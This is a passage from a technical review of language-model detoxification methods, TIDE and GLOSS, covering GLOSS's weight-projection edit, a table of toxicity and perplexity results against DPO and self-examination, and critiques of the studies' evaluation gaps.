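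At that temperature, each step of TIDE also requires scoring 72 continuations. Even if 90% of a model's continuations of a prompt were toxic, the chance that 72 independent attempts would all be toxic would be 0.9⁷², or about 1 in 2,000. An output filter that used Perspective and the same number of attempts might therefore do just as well, but the published comparisons don't include one. TIDE takes an average of nine seconds per prompt on Llama, compared with one second for RAD.

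Perplexity was the only measure of quality. The search can move the embeddings until their cosine similarity with the originals is just 0.2, so the model could end up responding to a different prompt. Ratings of relevance would show whether it does. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran TIDE on BOLD, the collection from which Welbl and colleagues took their Wikipedia sentences about actors and ethnic groups. On BOLD, Saglam and Kalogerias measured toxicity and perplexity, but not whether the continuations were still about those people.

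### GLOSS

To choose the directions that GLOSS removes from a model's weights, Duan and colleagues run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and find the main directions in which the feed-forward outputs differ at each layer. They keep the directions whose closest words overlap most with a list of bad words, and combine them into a small set of perpendicular directions $v_1, \ldots, v_r$. The new weights are

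$$W_{\text{new}} = \Big(I-\sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i v_i^{\top}\Big)W,$$

which means that the edited feed-forward layers can no longer write anything along those directions. Only 5 to 14 directions were necessary, out of 2,560 to 5,120.

The table shows Detoxify scores on the same 1,199 difficult prompts, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. In self-examination, the model checks its own output. If it finds the text harmful, it tries again up to three times before refusing to answer.

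| Model | Unmodified | DPO | Self-examination | GLOSS | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 (11.85) | 0.368 (12.85) | 0.275 (11.85) | 0.262 (14.03) | 0.473 (14.24) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 (10.60) | 0.392 (11.28) | 0.243 (10.62) | 0.253 (11.38) | 0.462 (13.83) |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 (13.24) | 0.367 (13.96) | 0.304 (13.23) | 0.283 (14.27) | 0.458 (14.89) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.427 (9.71) | 0.275 (10.71) | 0.248 (9.71) | 0.245 (11.16) | 0.413 (12.57) |

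GLOSS lowers toxicity more than DPO on all four models but also has higher perplexity, so the table doesn't show that it offers a better trade-off. Self-examination reaches almost the same toxicity as GLOSS with no real change in perplexity, but comparing them by perplexity is unfair to GLOSS. Self-examination doesn't alter the model's predictions of Wikipedia text, so perplexity doesn't reflect its drawbacks, which are refusals and extra computation. A fair test would have to count how often each method gives the user a useful answer.

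The last column helps to explain why GLOSS raises perplexity. Removing the same number of random directions raised perplexity at least as much but left toxicity almost unchanged, so GLOSS does find directions that matter for toxicity. But much of the damage may come from deleting any directions, since a network seems to use nearly all of them for something. On Llama, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by about 0.14 per token, whereas perfect detoxification would have lowered it slightly.

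Duan and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, test the edited models' accuracy on tasks, or check whether the models could still recognise abuse. They also didn't measure predictions about particular groups or in different dialects, although one of the directions they removed from Llama was close to the words "male" and "female".

Examples in the GLOSS paper suggest another drawback, which is that detoxification can change the events a text describes. One prompt breaks off in the middle of a woman's statement that a man "shoved his hand". The unmodified Llama model continued it with an account of a sexual assault, which scored 0.88 for toxicity. After GLOSS, the continuation scored 0.12 and was fluent and polite, but it described a theft instead, in which the man reaches into the woman's bag and goes through her wallet.
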